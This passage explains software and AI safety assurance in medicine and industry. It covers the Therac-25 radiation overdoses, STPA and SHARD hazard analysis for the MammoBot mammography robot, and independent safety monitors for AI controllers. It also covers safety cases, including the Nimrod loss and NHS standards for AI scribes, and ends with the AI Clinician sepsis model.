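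The machine stopped almost at once. It displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 dose units out of the 202 the operator had requested. She was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed "P" to proceed, and the machine fired again. At another clinic, a therapist counted an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

The patient was alone in a shielded room with the video link unplugged and the intercom broken. The first exposure felt like an electric shock, and he was getting up to find help when the second hit his arm. Later simulations put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second over an area of about a centimetre. He died five months later. The machine had displayed too low a dose because its radiation detectors could not accurately measure such an intense beam.

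AECL's engineers ran tests for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. One of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The clinic put it back into service on 7 April, and four days later the same operator made the same correction while treating another man, who died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her to repeat what she had done until they found that the overdose happened only when she made the correction quickly.

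After the operator entered the beam type, one software routine spent about eight seconds setting a series of magnets. It was supposed to check for corrections during that time, but a programming error made it stop checking after the first magnet. If she finished a correction in the remaining seconds, the routine kept the beam settings for X-rays. Another routine, running at the same time, detected the correction and turned the turntable to the position for electrons. The software didn't check whether the beam settings matched the turntable position. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the relative timing of tasks that run at the same time.

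The last accident, at Yakima in Washington State in January 1987, came from a different error. While waiting for the operator, the software repeatedly added one to a counter, and it checked the turntable only when the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. An operator pressed the "set" button just as the counter returned to zero, and the patient received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

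### The interlocks that AECL left out

An older machine, the Therac-20, had the same software error that led to the Tyler deaths. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses blew on the Therac-20 there whenever a new class of students began training on it. After hearing about Tyler, he found that certain ways of editing the prescription triggered the software error and blew the fuses. The Therac-20 had independent protective circuits that kept the beam from turning on in those cases. AECL had decided not to duplicate all such hardware on the Therac-25 and relied on software for much of the same protection.

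This is close to a controlled comparison, because the same error blew fuses when the interlocks were present and killed two people when they were absent. Leveson and Turner conclude that software with a good record is not necessarily safe when reused in a new machine.

The case also shows a weakness in the "no worse than before" criterion. The FDA accepted the Therac-25 as substantially equivalent to an existing product, although the machine lacked safeguards that its predecessor had.

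### Why a failure rate says little about software

AECL's March 1983 safety analysis used a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The analysis assigned a probability of 1 in 100 billion to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 in a billion to "Computer selects wrong mode". Something close to a wrong-mode selection happened at Tyler twice in three weeks.

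The report did not justify either figure. It assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left any that remained out of the analysis. It also assumed that software does not wear out, so the computer could fail only because of faulty hardware or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. The assumption about wear is true, but it is a reason to distrust the figures.

A failure rate makes sense for a valve because valves wear out at different times, and engineers can count how many fail per million hours. Copies of a program are identical, so if one contains a design error, they all do, and each will go wrong whenever the triggering conditions occur. How often that happens depends on the people and equipment around the program. In Chicago, the fuses might blow three times in one week and then not for months, because the students had learned to use the console while the software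 stayed the same.

A record without accidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The clinic at Tyler had treated more than 500 patients before its first accident. By the statistical rule applied earlier to the infusion pump, that record supports only the claim that overdoses affect no more than about 1 in 170 patients. Even that claim assumes that future operators type as past ones did, and the operator at Tyler had become faster with practice.

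The calculated figures also misled hospital staff. After an overdose at Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL blamed a faulty switch, though it admitted to the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause. It changed the design and told hospitals that safety had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. When a patient at Yakima developed striped burns that December, the staff ruled out the machine, partly because of this claim. They x-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes.

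Fault trees are still useful. AECL's analysis after the accidents did include software, but it applied a single failure rate to every kind of software error. Leveson and Turner compare this to giving every possible fault in a car the same rate. They accept, however, that the trees showed which single failures could lead to an overdose, and the analysis led AECL to make ten hardware changes.

### From losses to constraints

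Leveson later developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe instructions as well as failed parts. An STPA of the Therac-25, done with hindsight, might run as follows.

1. **Losses.** The analysts list the outcomes they want to prevent. Radiation injures a patient, or a tumour goes untreated.
2. **Hazards.** They list the states of the whole system that could lead to those losses, such as the stronger beam reaching a patient without the target and filter in its path. (ISO 14971 would often call this a hazardous situation.)
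3. **Control structure.** They draw who or what gives instructions to what, and what information comes back. The operator instructs the software, which controls the turntable, magnets and beam. Switches report the turntable's position, detectors report the dose, and the screen passes some of this to the operator.
4. **Unsafe control actions.** They take each instruction and ask when it would be dangerous. The table below does this for switching on the beam.
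5. **Causal scenarios.** They ask why a person or program might give the instruction at the wrong moment. The software might hold an outdated prescription, or the operator might believe a false reading of a low dose.
6. **Constraints.** They turn the answers into rules for the design. For example, the beam must stay off unless a sensor independent of the software confirms that the turntable is in the right position.

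| How the instruction can be unsafe | Switching on the Therac-25's beam |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the patient needs it | The tumour goes untreated |
| Someone gives it in the wrong circumstances | The turntable is in the wrong position |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The software has not finished acting on a correction |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The beam stays on after the dose has become dangerous |

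Other methods, such as failure mode and effect analysis, start from component failures. The analyst takes each part in turn and asks what would happen if it failed. This suits a hazard like a broken turntable switch, but at Tyler the routines ran exactly as written, and the magnets and turntable responded as commanded. The third row of the table would have led an analyst to the right question before anyone had looked at the code, although that row is easy to write in hindsight.

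STPA produces no probabilities, so it can show that an action is dangerous but not how often it will happen. Manufacturers who follow ISO 14971 still have to estimate that frequency by other means, and they may have no good way to do so for software.

### MammoBot

MammoBot is a prototype robot for supporting patients during X-ray mammography. The examination requires patients to hold awkward positions, and staff cannot support them because of the radiation. Tens of thousands of eligible women in the UK, many of them wheelchair users, therefore face serious barriers to breast screening. MammoBot's two robotic arms support the patient under her arms. It uses thermal sensors to estimate her posture and force sensors in its wrists to regulate how firmly it pushes.

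Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, looked for hazards early enough to change the design. They first modelled the whole examination with help from radiographers, radiologists and people with reduced mobility. In the first four of its eight phases, the system starts up, identifies the next X-ray view, determines the patient's posture and plans a path for the robot's arms. The arms then move the patient into position and make small adjustments, the radiographer takes the X-ray, and the robot releases the patient. Checks between the phases determine whether the examination may continue.

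The team then applied two methods to this model. One was Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), which adapts a brainstorming technique from the process industries. Analysts take each step and consider five ways in which it could depart from the plan. Each departure gets a level, from "High" for a credible path to harm down to "Annoyance" for a delay or mild anxiety. These are the results for releasing the patient, slightly shortened:

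| Guide word | What happens | Possible effect | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The robot does not release her | She is stuck in position and tires | Annoyance |
| Commission | It releases her when nobody intended it | She may lose her balance | High |
| Early | It releases her before she is steady | She shifts unexpectedly | High |
| Late | It releases her after a delay | Discomfort | Annoyance |
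| Value | Its arms are too stiff or too slack | Too little comfort or too little support | Medium |

The team used the other method, STPA, only for people's actions. They found 35 unsafe actions by radiographers or patients, and seven common errors that could occur at any stage, such as trusting the automation too much. A radiographer might approve a movement without checking its safety margins, or a patient might flinch when the arms start to move or be unable to say she is in pain.

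Many of the hazards concerned timing. The robot might plan a movement while the patient was still getting into position, or start moving before she was ready. Slow speech recognition might delay its response to "stop". Both analyses included an X-ray taken before the patient was steady, which could blur the image and mean a second dose of radiation. The cause given in the SHARD analysis was a failed interlock or wrong status signal, while in the STPA analysis it was a radiographer in a hurry.

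The team tightened all 19 of its original requirements and added eight. One had required the robot to respond to the radiographer within a second. The new version measures that second only from when the system has fully started up, the patient's posture is valid and she is ready. After any interruption, the system must recheck her posture, the planned path and her readiness. The X-ray must stay locked until she is steady, the arms are still, she has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed, all at the same time. These requirements make the patient's safety depend less on people acting at the right moment. Patients cannot be expected to learn how the robot behaves, since they would encounter it only once every three years.

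Several requirements are not yet testable. One requires a "minimum stabilisation period" after a change of posture but does not specify its length. A longer wait makes a premature X-ray less likely, but it also keeps a tired patient in an uncomfortable position, and she may move and restart the wait.

The study did not test whether any of this makes the robot safer. The team had tried the prototype on a weighted mannequin and on one of its own members, next to a mock-up of an X-ray machine. The hazard analysis rests on a model of the examination and on expert judgement, and Stefanakos and colleagues present it as input to later testing. They write that using both methods revealed hazards that either alone would probably have missed. That is plausible, but they used SHARD for the technical faults and STPA for the human errors, so the study cannot show what either method would have found on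 its own.

### Safety without assuring the AI

AECL's final repairs to the Therac-25 corrected the known software errors and added safeguards in case others remained. A new circuit shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse, whatever the software was doing, and a separate sensor detected the turntable's position. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote that nobody could be certain of having found every software problem, but he was confident that the new safeguards would prevent another catastrophe.

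Winther and Fredriksen (2025) make the same argument about AI in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*. They argue that testing alone cannot show that a large neural network is reliable enough for a safety-critical job, and that formal mathematical proof is impractical for networks of that size. Developers could choose simpler AI or restrict what it learns, but they would lose some of the performance that made it attractive. Because people usually want AI for reasons other than safety, Winther and Fredriksen would let it run the process and leave safety to conventional technology, as nuclear plants do with reactor shutdown systems.

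If a plant already has an independent safety system, its engineers can add an AI controller, keep the old controller as a backup, and install a monitor that switches back to it when the process drifts. If the AI behaves badly, the worst result should be an unnecessary shutdown, which Winther and Fredriksen class as a reliability problem. The engineers have to show that the AI and the monitor cannot interfere with the safety system, but they do not have to explain how the AI works, and the AI can keep learning.

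Without an independent safety system, the monitor and the old controller have to keep the plant safe between them. The engineers must then support three claims:

- The monitor notices when the process leaves its permitted limits and hands over control in time.
- The old controller can prevent an unsafe state from wherever it takes over.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can stop the old controller from doing so.

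How quickly a safety check must act depends on how fast the process can become dangerous. The Therac-25 already had a check that cut off the beam after three high readings, but this took 0.3 seconds, long enough to deliver a fatal dose. The new circuit cut off the beam after one high reading.

The monitor must also be able to recognise danger without using AI. Winther and Fredriksen suggest laying a cable under the road so that a car can follow it and stay in its lane without AI. This would work, but it would require digging up the roads. They accept that AI may sometimes be the only realistic option in autonomous driving.

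### When stopping also harms

Winther and Fredriksen discuss industrial plants and transport, and give no medical example. Their approach works best when a system has a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without harming anyone, such as a train stopped at a red signal. Patients, however, are often in danger before the machine does anything, and may need it to keep running.

A monitor on an infusion pump shows the difference, again with invented figures. Suppose an AI controller sets a dangerously high rate in 100 out of a million infusions, and 1 in 5 of those patients is harmed, for a total of 20. A monitor that stops the pump in 95 of the 100 cases would reduce this to 1. But suppose it also stops the pump needlessly in 10,000 infusions, or 1 in 100. If the drug is a painkiller and a sudden stop harms 1 patient in 10,000, the needless stops add one case, and the total falls from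 20 to 2. If the drug maintains blood pressure and a sudden stop harms 1 patient in 200, the needless stops alone harm 50, so the same monitor makes the pump more dangerous.

Even with the Therac-25, switching the machine off was safe only for a while. Interrupting one treatment does little harm, but in February 1987 the FDA had AECL advise clinics to stop routine use of the machine, and the halt lasted until August. For someone with a growing tumour, six months without treatment could be worse than a small risk of an overdose. The FDA therefore allowed treatment when a patient's need outweighed the risk, provided that staff took extreme caution. In effect, clinics had to decide for each patient whether to accept the remaining risk, when neither they nor AECL could say how large it was. Leveson and Turner write that deciding when to forbid a device that also saves lives "has no simple answer",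 and that science and engineering cannot settle it alone.

Treatment advice is even harder to protect with independent limits. A fixed upper limit can block a tenfold overdose, but it cannot detect that a permitted dose is too low for a particular patient. An AI that recommends drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has no harmless default, because giving nothing can also kill. The usual fallback is a clinician, who must notice the error and have time to act. Independent limits are still worth having because they prevent some of the worst errors with little effort, but the rest of the AI's behaviour needs separate evidence of safety.

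Simple hardware can limit how hard MammoBot's arms push, and an emergency stop can cut their power. But the patient needs the robot because she cannot hold herself up, and the team's analysis gives an unintended release the highest hazard level. One requirement it added is that the robot adopt a "low-force, low-rigidity safe posture" after a fault, before anyone intervenes. She may fall if the arms go slack, or be stuck in a painful position if they lock. Staff cannot be at her side while the X-ray is on, so a better fallback would be for the arms to support her weight gently until someone reaches her. The requirement would have to state how long the arms must support her after a fault, including a loss of power, and the hospital would have to show that staff can reach her in that time.

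## The Nimrod aircraft and NHS software: what a safety case shows

To show that staff can reach MammoBot's patient in time, a hospital could start by timing how long they take. It would then have to explain which rooms and shifts the timings came from, and why they should hold on a busier day. In a safety case, engineers set out this kind of reasoning for every important hazard of a system. The report a company gives its regulator only summarises the safety case as it stood on one date.

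### A claim about an AI scribe

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Suppose a clinic is worried about wrong drug doses, because another doctor may later prescribe from the note. The table gives one small part of its safety case, with invented figures.

| Part | What the clinic writes | Shape in a diagram |
|---|---|---|
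| Claim | A wrong dose from the scribe enters the signed record in at most 1 of 10,000 consultations | Rectangle |
| Context | Adult outpatients who speak English, one doctor and one patient in a quiet room, version 4 of the software | Rounded rectangle |
| Argument | The scribe must write a wrong dose and the doctor must miss it, so the clinic measures how often each happens | Parallelogram |
| Evidence | Staff compared 3,000 drafts with recordings and found 6 wrong doses. They planted 200 wrong doses in other drafts, and doctors missed 10 | Circle |
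| Assumption | Doctors read drafts as carefully on an ordinary day as they did in the test | Oval marked "A" |

Multiplying the two results gives the figure in the claim:

6/3,000 × 10/200 = 1/500 × 1/20 = 1/10,000

A careful reviewer would still object that, with only six wrong doses in the sample, the true rate could be twice as high, so the evidence supports "about 1 in 10,000" better than "at most 1 in 10,000". The calculation also assumes that doctors spot the scribe's own errors at least as easily as the planted ones, but they may miss more of them if the scribe's wrong doses tend to look plausible. Because the clinic has written its argument down, the reviewer can identify exactly which step each objection affects.

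The shapes come from Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the usual way to draw these arguments. The claim, which GSN calls a goal, is at the top. Arrows lead down from it through the argument to smaller claims and then to evidence, with context and assumptions at the side. A diamond under a claim means nobody has supported that claim yet. In a full safety case, the claim about doses would be one of many under a top claim that the scribe is acceptably safe for this clinic.

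### Why operators argue their own case

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates their adoption to 1965 and describes it as part of a change in regulation. Under the older approach, governments wrote detailed rules and inspectors checked that companies followed them. The rules often came after an accident and fell behind when the technology changed. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets goals and the operator has to show how it meets them.

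Other industries adopted safety cases after disasters of their own. In 1988, an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who chaired the inquiry, called safety cases "the means by which the operator demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities", a phrase that the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* quotes. Britain's railways adopted them after accidents in the late 1980s, and owners of high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

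Safety cases were in use before they included an explicit, structured argument. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) credits this form of argument mainly to work in the 1990s by Tim Kelly and John McDermid at the University of York and by Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield at the consultancy Adelard. They drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of informal reasoning.

This approach suits AI, which changes faster than anyone can write rules for it. The weakness of the approach is that the people who write the safety argument usually want to conclude that the system is safe.

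### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. The fire was in a compartment low in the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, and all 14 people on board died.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent investigation led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concludes that fuel probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The manufacturers had created the danger in three stages. They fitted the duct in about 1969, added a cooling system that drew on it in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

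The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the government set up after the review, describes this as a loss without a technical failure, because the valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it both worked as designed. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers (Haddon-Cave, 2017), calls it "a pure technical failure". In both accounts, the design was at fault. As with the Therac-25 at Tyler, an analyst who asked only which parts might break could have missed the hazard.

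The Nimrod had a safety case whose purpose was to find such hazards. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team drew it up between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave believes that proper skill and care would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the accident. Instead, the safety case contained factual errors that the Military Aviation Authority's manual describes in detail:

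| Statement in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | Some parts had no insulation, and elsewhere it had gaps or was in poor condition |
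| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988 |

In the terms of the scribe example, the suppression system was evidence that did not exist, and the duct's limited use was a false assumption. Someone could have found the first error by looking inside the compartment and the second by asking a flight crew when the duct was on. But almost nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, knew that the safety case existed.

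The analysis was also unfinished. BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct. According to Haddon-Cave, the company deliberately did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team later classed the duct hazard as "Tolerable", although Haddon-Cave thinks it plainly was not. None of the three organisations had examined the risk properly, and the crews who bore it had no say.

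Haddon-Cave traces much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That belief persisted even after a direct warning in November 2004, when the duct ruptured on another Nimrod while work on the safety case was still under way.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases, provided they became shorter and maintainers and flight crews had a major role in writing them. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's (2009) statement on the *Nimrod Review*. The new name did not last; the Military Aviation Authority's manual still calls them safety cases.

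### Whether safety cases work

Nancy Leveson, who reconstructed the Therac-25 accidents, had a more basic objection, which is that people who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias among the problems she sees. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown it is difficult, or even impossible, to avoid. For example, a team trying to show that an AI scribe is safe may record consultations in a quiet room, while a team looking for ways it could hurt someone is more likely to test it with a crying child or an interpreter in the room. For this reason, Leveson's own method, STPA, starts from the losses to be prevented.

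As a partial answer, Kelly and McDermid wanted safety case authors to argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and to state where more work is needed. Haddon-Cave endorsed this approach. Kelly warned that a safety case needs a skilled critic as well as a skilled author, and that the critic is often missing. He thought complicated diagrams make this worse, because they give authors and readers unjustified confidence. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN drawings that were yards long.

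These remedies depend on who does the challenging. QinetiQ was named independent adviser on the Nimrod but signed off work it had not read. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists the related criticism that the value of safety cases depends on the regulatory culture around them.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They reject some other criticisms, such as the claim that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. A single early safety case would refute that claim, but engineers do write some of them late. Kelly described "apologetic" safety cases, which engineers assemble after the design is final and a redesign has become too expensive. Work on the Nimrod's safety case began more than 30 years after XV230 entered service.

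In a passage quoted in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, "have experienced much higher accident rates". Peter Wilkinson, the reviewer, calls this a bold statement. Higher accident rates offshore are weak evidence against safety cases, since Britain introduced them there because the work had proved so dangerous. A better test would compare accident rates in similar operations with and without safety cases, allowing for differences in equipment and weather.

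Hardly anyone has done such research. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who all work in the field, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. The main review they found relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners, and they describe reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. Patrick Graydon has since turned some of the claimed benefits into testable hypotheses, but Habli, Alexander and Hawkins find that these hypotheses do not form a coherent whole.

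They reply that most safety activities have just as little evidence behind them, because accidents are rare and companies seldom share their data. They think a safety case should be compared with whatever else the same money would buy, such as closer compliance with a detailed technical standard. They also want researchers to study how writing a safety case changes what engineers do. A hospital could help by recording how many hazards the work uncovered and how many software changes followed. If both numbers were zero, its staff would have reason to suspect that the safety case was a paperwork exercise.

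Mark Sujan, a York safety researcher, argued in 2016 that safety cases can bring real benefits, but that organisations adopt them without conclusive evidence because they seem sensible. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, which Sujan co-wrote, Habli and colleagues write that the main strength of safety cases is the open, continual attention to safety they encourage, and that without this attitude they can degenerate into bureaucracy. This is plausible, but it makes safety cases hard to test, because their defenders can blame any failure on the wrong attitude.

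### The maker's duties and the hospital's

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two standards for the safety of health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes both. A manufacturer must manage clinical risks in proportion to their size, appoint a clinical safety officer, and keep safety documents, including a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log, which is a running list of hazards and their controls. A hospital or GP practice that deploys the software must assess and manage the risks again in its own setting.

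For a scribe, the manufacturer's hazard log might include a missing penicillin allergy, an examination that never took place, or a father's heart disease recorded as the patient's. The manufacturer could highlight every drug and dose in the draft and link each one to the matching moment in the recording. It would probably also list the doctor's review as a control. But the manufacturer cannot make a doctor read the draft, so the hospital has to provide the time and training for the review and check that it happens.

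The standards therefore divide one safety argument between the manufacturer and the hospital, and what the manufacturer assumes becomes a task for the hospital. If nobody does that task, more of the scribe's errors can reach patients' records. For example, if tired doctors missed 1 wrong dose in 4 rather than 1 in 20, the rate of wrong doses in signed notes would rise from 1 in 10,000 consultations to 1 in 2,000. A hospital with 500,000 consultations a year would then have 250 wrong doses in its records instead of 50, with no change to the software. The Nimrod's safety case failed in a similar way, because it was based on one use of the duct and the crews used it differently.

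According to the supporting information for the review, health and care bodies must still only "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply. NHS England nonetheless calls the standards "mandatory" on its consultation page and tells developers in *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* that compliance is "legally required". Parliament has strengthened the underlying law, which has provided for a duty to comply with such standards since 7 July 2025 and has allowed that duty to extend to IT suppliers since 5 February 2026. NHS England expects to use these powers in future versions of the standards.

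The current versions date from 2018. NHS England lists ambient voice technologies, which include AI scribes, among the newer tools whose risks the standards do not adequately address. One difficulty is that developers now release small changes continually. The clinic's evidence came from version 4 of its scribe, and a new language model in version 5 could make different mistakes. Someone has to decide, preferably before an update arrives, which changes are large enough to need new tests.

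Compliance is another problem. In January 2025, clinical safety officers warned that hospitals' past failures to follow the standards could put patients at risk, according to a Digital Health report carried by the news aggregator Mediformatica. NHS England held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025, which consistently found the means of enforcing compliance insufficient and asked for better tracking and clearer consequences. These are the views of people who work with the standards, and they do not show how many hospitals fail to comply or how many patients are harmed as a result.

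The groups also supported keeping the requirements mandatory and thought no existing standard could replace them. The participants included clinical safety officers, whose jobs depend on the standards, so the groups' support is weaker evidence than their criticism. A public consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026, and NHS England plans to publish its proposals after analysing the responses.

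### The BIG argument and SACE

Neither half of the scribe's safety case covers everything that could go wrong for patients. Habli and colleagues propose connecting the parts with a structure they call the Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument.

Its top layer is ethical. For the scribe, it would include the claim that benefits and risks are shared fairly among everyone affected. If the scribe saved doctors an hour a day but made more mistakes with patients who have strong accents, the hospital would have to correct the imbalance or justify it. This layer also covers privacy and a patient's freedom to refuse to be recorded.

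The next layer covers the whole system in use, including the microphones, the record software and the doctor's review. The layer below that contains the argument about the AI model. Developers use one template, based on a York method called AMLAS, for a single-purpose model and another for a general-purpose model. They can link the two templates when they adapt a general-purpose language model to one job, as the makers of a scribe might.

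The links between the layers matter most, because developers who follow the BIG argument have to trace each target for the model back to a harm. For the scribe, an overall accuracy figure would not be enough, and they would have to measure errors in doses separately.

For the system layer, Habli and colleagues use York's guidance, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE). Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Developers have to support this claim both for the conditions the system was designed for and for when it leaves them. If an interpreter joins a consultation, for example, the scribe might have to stop drafting and prompt the doctor to write the note by hand. If it carried on, the doctor might not realise that the evidence, which came from quiet rooms with two speakers, no longer applied.

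Developers then identify hazardous scenarios and derive safety requirements from them, first for the whole system and then in more detail for its parts. Habli and colleagues illustrate this with a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires. Emergency services might miss a real fire or travel to one that does not exist. The service must therefore locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start, and recognise 95 per cent of the active fires the satellite captures. It must also raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month.

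The limit on false alarms is a "no worse than before" criterion, so it has the weaknesses described earlier. It also conflicts with the detection target, because a more sensitive detector usually raises more false alarms. SACE helps a team state such requirements and explain where they came from, but people still have to decide how many wasted journeys to accept for each additional fire detected.

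The team also needs to know how people really work. Habli and colleagues cite a study of drug infusions in intensive care, where the written procedure requires a prescription before a nurse gives a drug. In an emergency, a doctor may tell the nurse to start at once and write the prescription afterwards. Software that required an electronic prescription first would follow the procedure but delay treatment in an emergency.

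SACE also requires a separate argument about confidence wherever the safety argument depends on something uncertain, such as whether the developers have found all the hazardous scenarios. They have to explain how they searched, who reviewed the list and how they keep it up to date. For the Nimrod, such an explanation might have revealed that nobody had consulted the crews.

The BIG argument is still a template. Habli and colleagues draw their examples from separate projects, including a robot that helps people dress, and do not present a single safety case that covers every layer. They acknowledge that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into requirements, and call for case studies of real systems.

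### How far to believe the argument

Some researchers try to calculate how confident people should be in a safety case. They assign a level of confidence to each piece of evidence and combine the levels up to the top claim. Suppose the scribe's top claim depends on ten smaller claims, and the clinic is 95 per cent confident in each. If the doubts are independent, its confidence that all ten are true is

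0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

If all the doubts have the same source, such as one unrepresentative set of recordings, it could be as high as 95 per cent. The clinic would have to know how its doubts are related, which is often as uncertain as the claims themselves.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2017) wrote that they knew of little evidence that any such technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer rather than a controlled experiment or a historical study. A calculation cannot correct false evidence or include a hazard that nobody has listed. Counting the imaginary fire suppression system as evidence would have raised the calculated confidence in the Nimrod.

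Assurance 2.0, a newer approach, still includes ways of combining confidence but adds a deliberate search for defeaters, or reasons why a claim might be false, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). The team writes each defeater into the safety case and then has to answer it. This counters confirmation bias directly, although a team can still choose only the doubts it knows how to answer.

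An obvious defeater for the scribe is that doctors will read the drafts less carefully after a few months. No test before release can rule this out. The clinic could compare a sample of signed notes with their recordings every three months and stop using the scribe if too many errors got through. It would then have to keep recordings of private conversations for longer, and patients would have to accept the added privacy risk.

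## The AI Clinician: safety requirements for a learned sepsis treatment

A clinic can check an AI scribe's note against a recording of the consultation, but recommendations for treating sepsis are harder to check because often nobody knows what the right dose would have been. The AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London, recommends doses of two sepsis treatments to intensive care doctors. Some of its developers later worked with safety engineers at the University of York to define which recommendations would be dangerous, and retrained the model to make fewer of them.

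### Fluids and vasopressors

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure can fall so low that the organs no longer get enough oxygen. Besides treating the infection, doctors can raise the pressure by giving fluid through a vein, which increases the volume of blood, or by giving vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. If fluid alone cannot maintain the pressure, the patient is in septic shock. More than 40 per cent of patients in septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020).

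Both treatments can also do harm. Excess fluid builds up in the body and can damage organs, while too much vasopressor can cause bleeding or a stroke. Doctors have traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) above 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). They gave fluid until it stopped helping, then started vasopressors. Habli, Lawton and Porter write that a single target now looks inappropriate and that the balance between the two treatments is still disputed.

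In CLOVERS, a large US trial, patients did equally well whether they received more fluid or earlier vasopressors (Medical Xpress, 2023). Some patients could still do better with more fluid and others with less, with the differences cancelling out in the average. If so, a program that could tell these patients apart would save lives.

### How the model learned its doses

The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions bring the most reward over time. Such programs usually learn by trial and error, which would be unethical with patients. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues instead used records of treatments doctors had already given. They took 17,083 intensive care admissions with sepsis at a Boston hospital from the MIMIC-III database and trained the model on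 80 per cent of them.

1. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into 4-hour steps. Each step had 48 features, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results.
2. They grouped similar steps into 750 states, so that each state stands for patients in roughly the same condition.
3. They sorted fluid doses into five levels and vasopressor doses into five, which gives 25 possible actions.
4. They counted how often each action in each state led to each other state. They left out any transition that occurred fewer than five times, so that the model could recommend only treatments doctors used fairly often.
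5. They set a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The program then calculated which action in each state had the highest expected reward.

The resulting policy lists one recommended action for each state. Komorowski and colleagues tested it on a second database, with 79,073 admissions from across the US. The model would have given vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the doctors, and less fluid on average than they did. On the reward scale, the model's policy had an estimated value of 84.5 and the doctors' 56.9. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the model's recommendations.

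### Intention and specification

An intensive care doctor intends to restore a patient's circulation without doing harm, using all the information in the records and at the bedside. The AI Clinician's specification contains 48 features, 25 actions and one reward. The difference between the doctor's intention and this specification is the under-specificity described earlier, which *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) calls the semantic gap.

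Habli, Lawton and Porter describe two ways the software could work as designed and still miss something a doctor might notice. Patients lose fluid in ways that no device records, for example through the skin and breath, so the model has an incomplete account of the patient's fluid. It might recommend more when a doctor can see that the patient is already waterlogged. A doctor may also disregard a wildly abnormal blood result because someone probably mixed up or mishandled the sample, while the model would treat the result as true.

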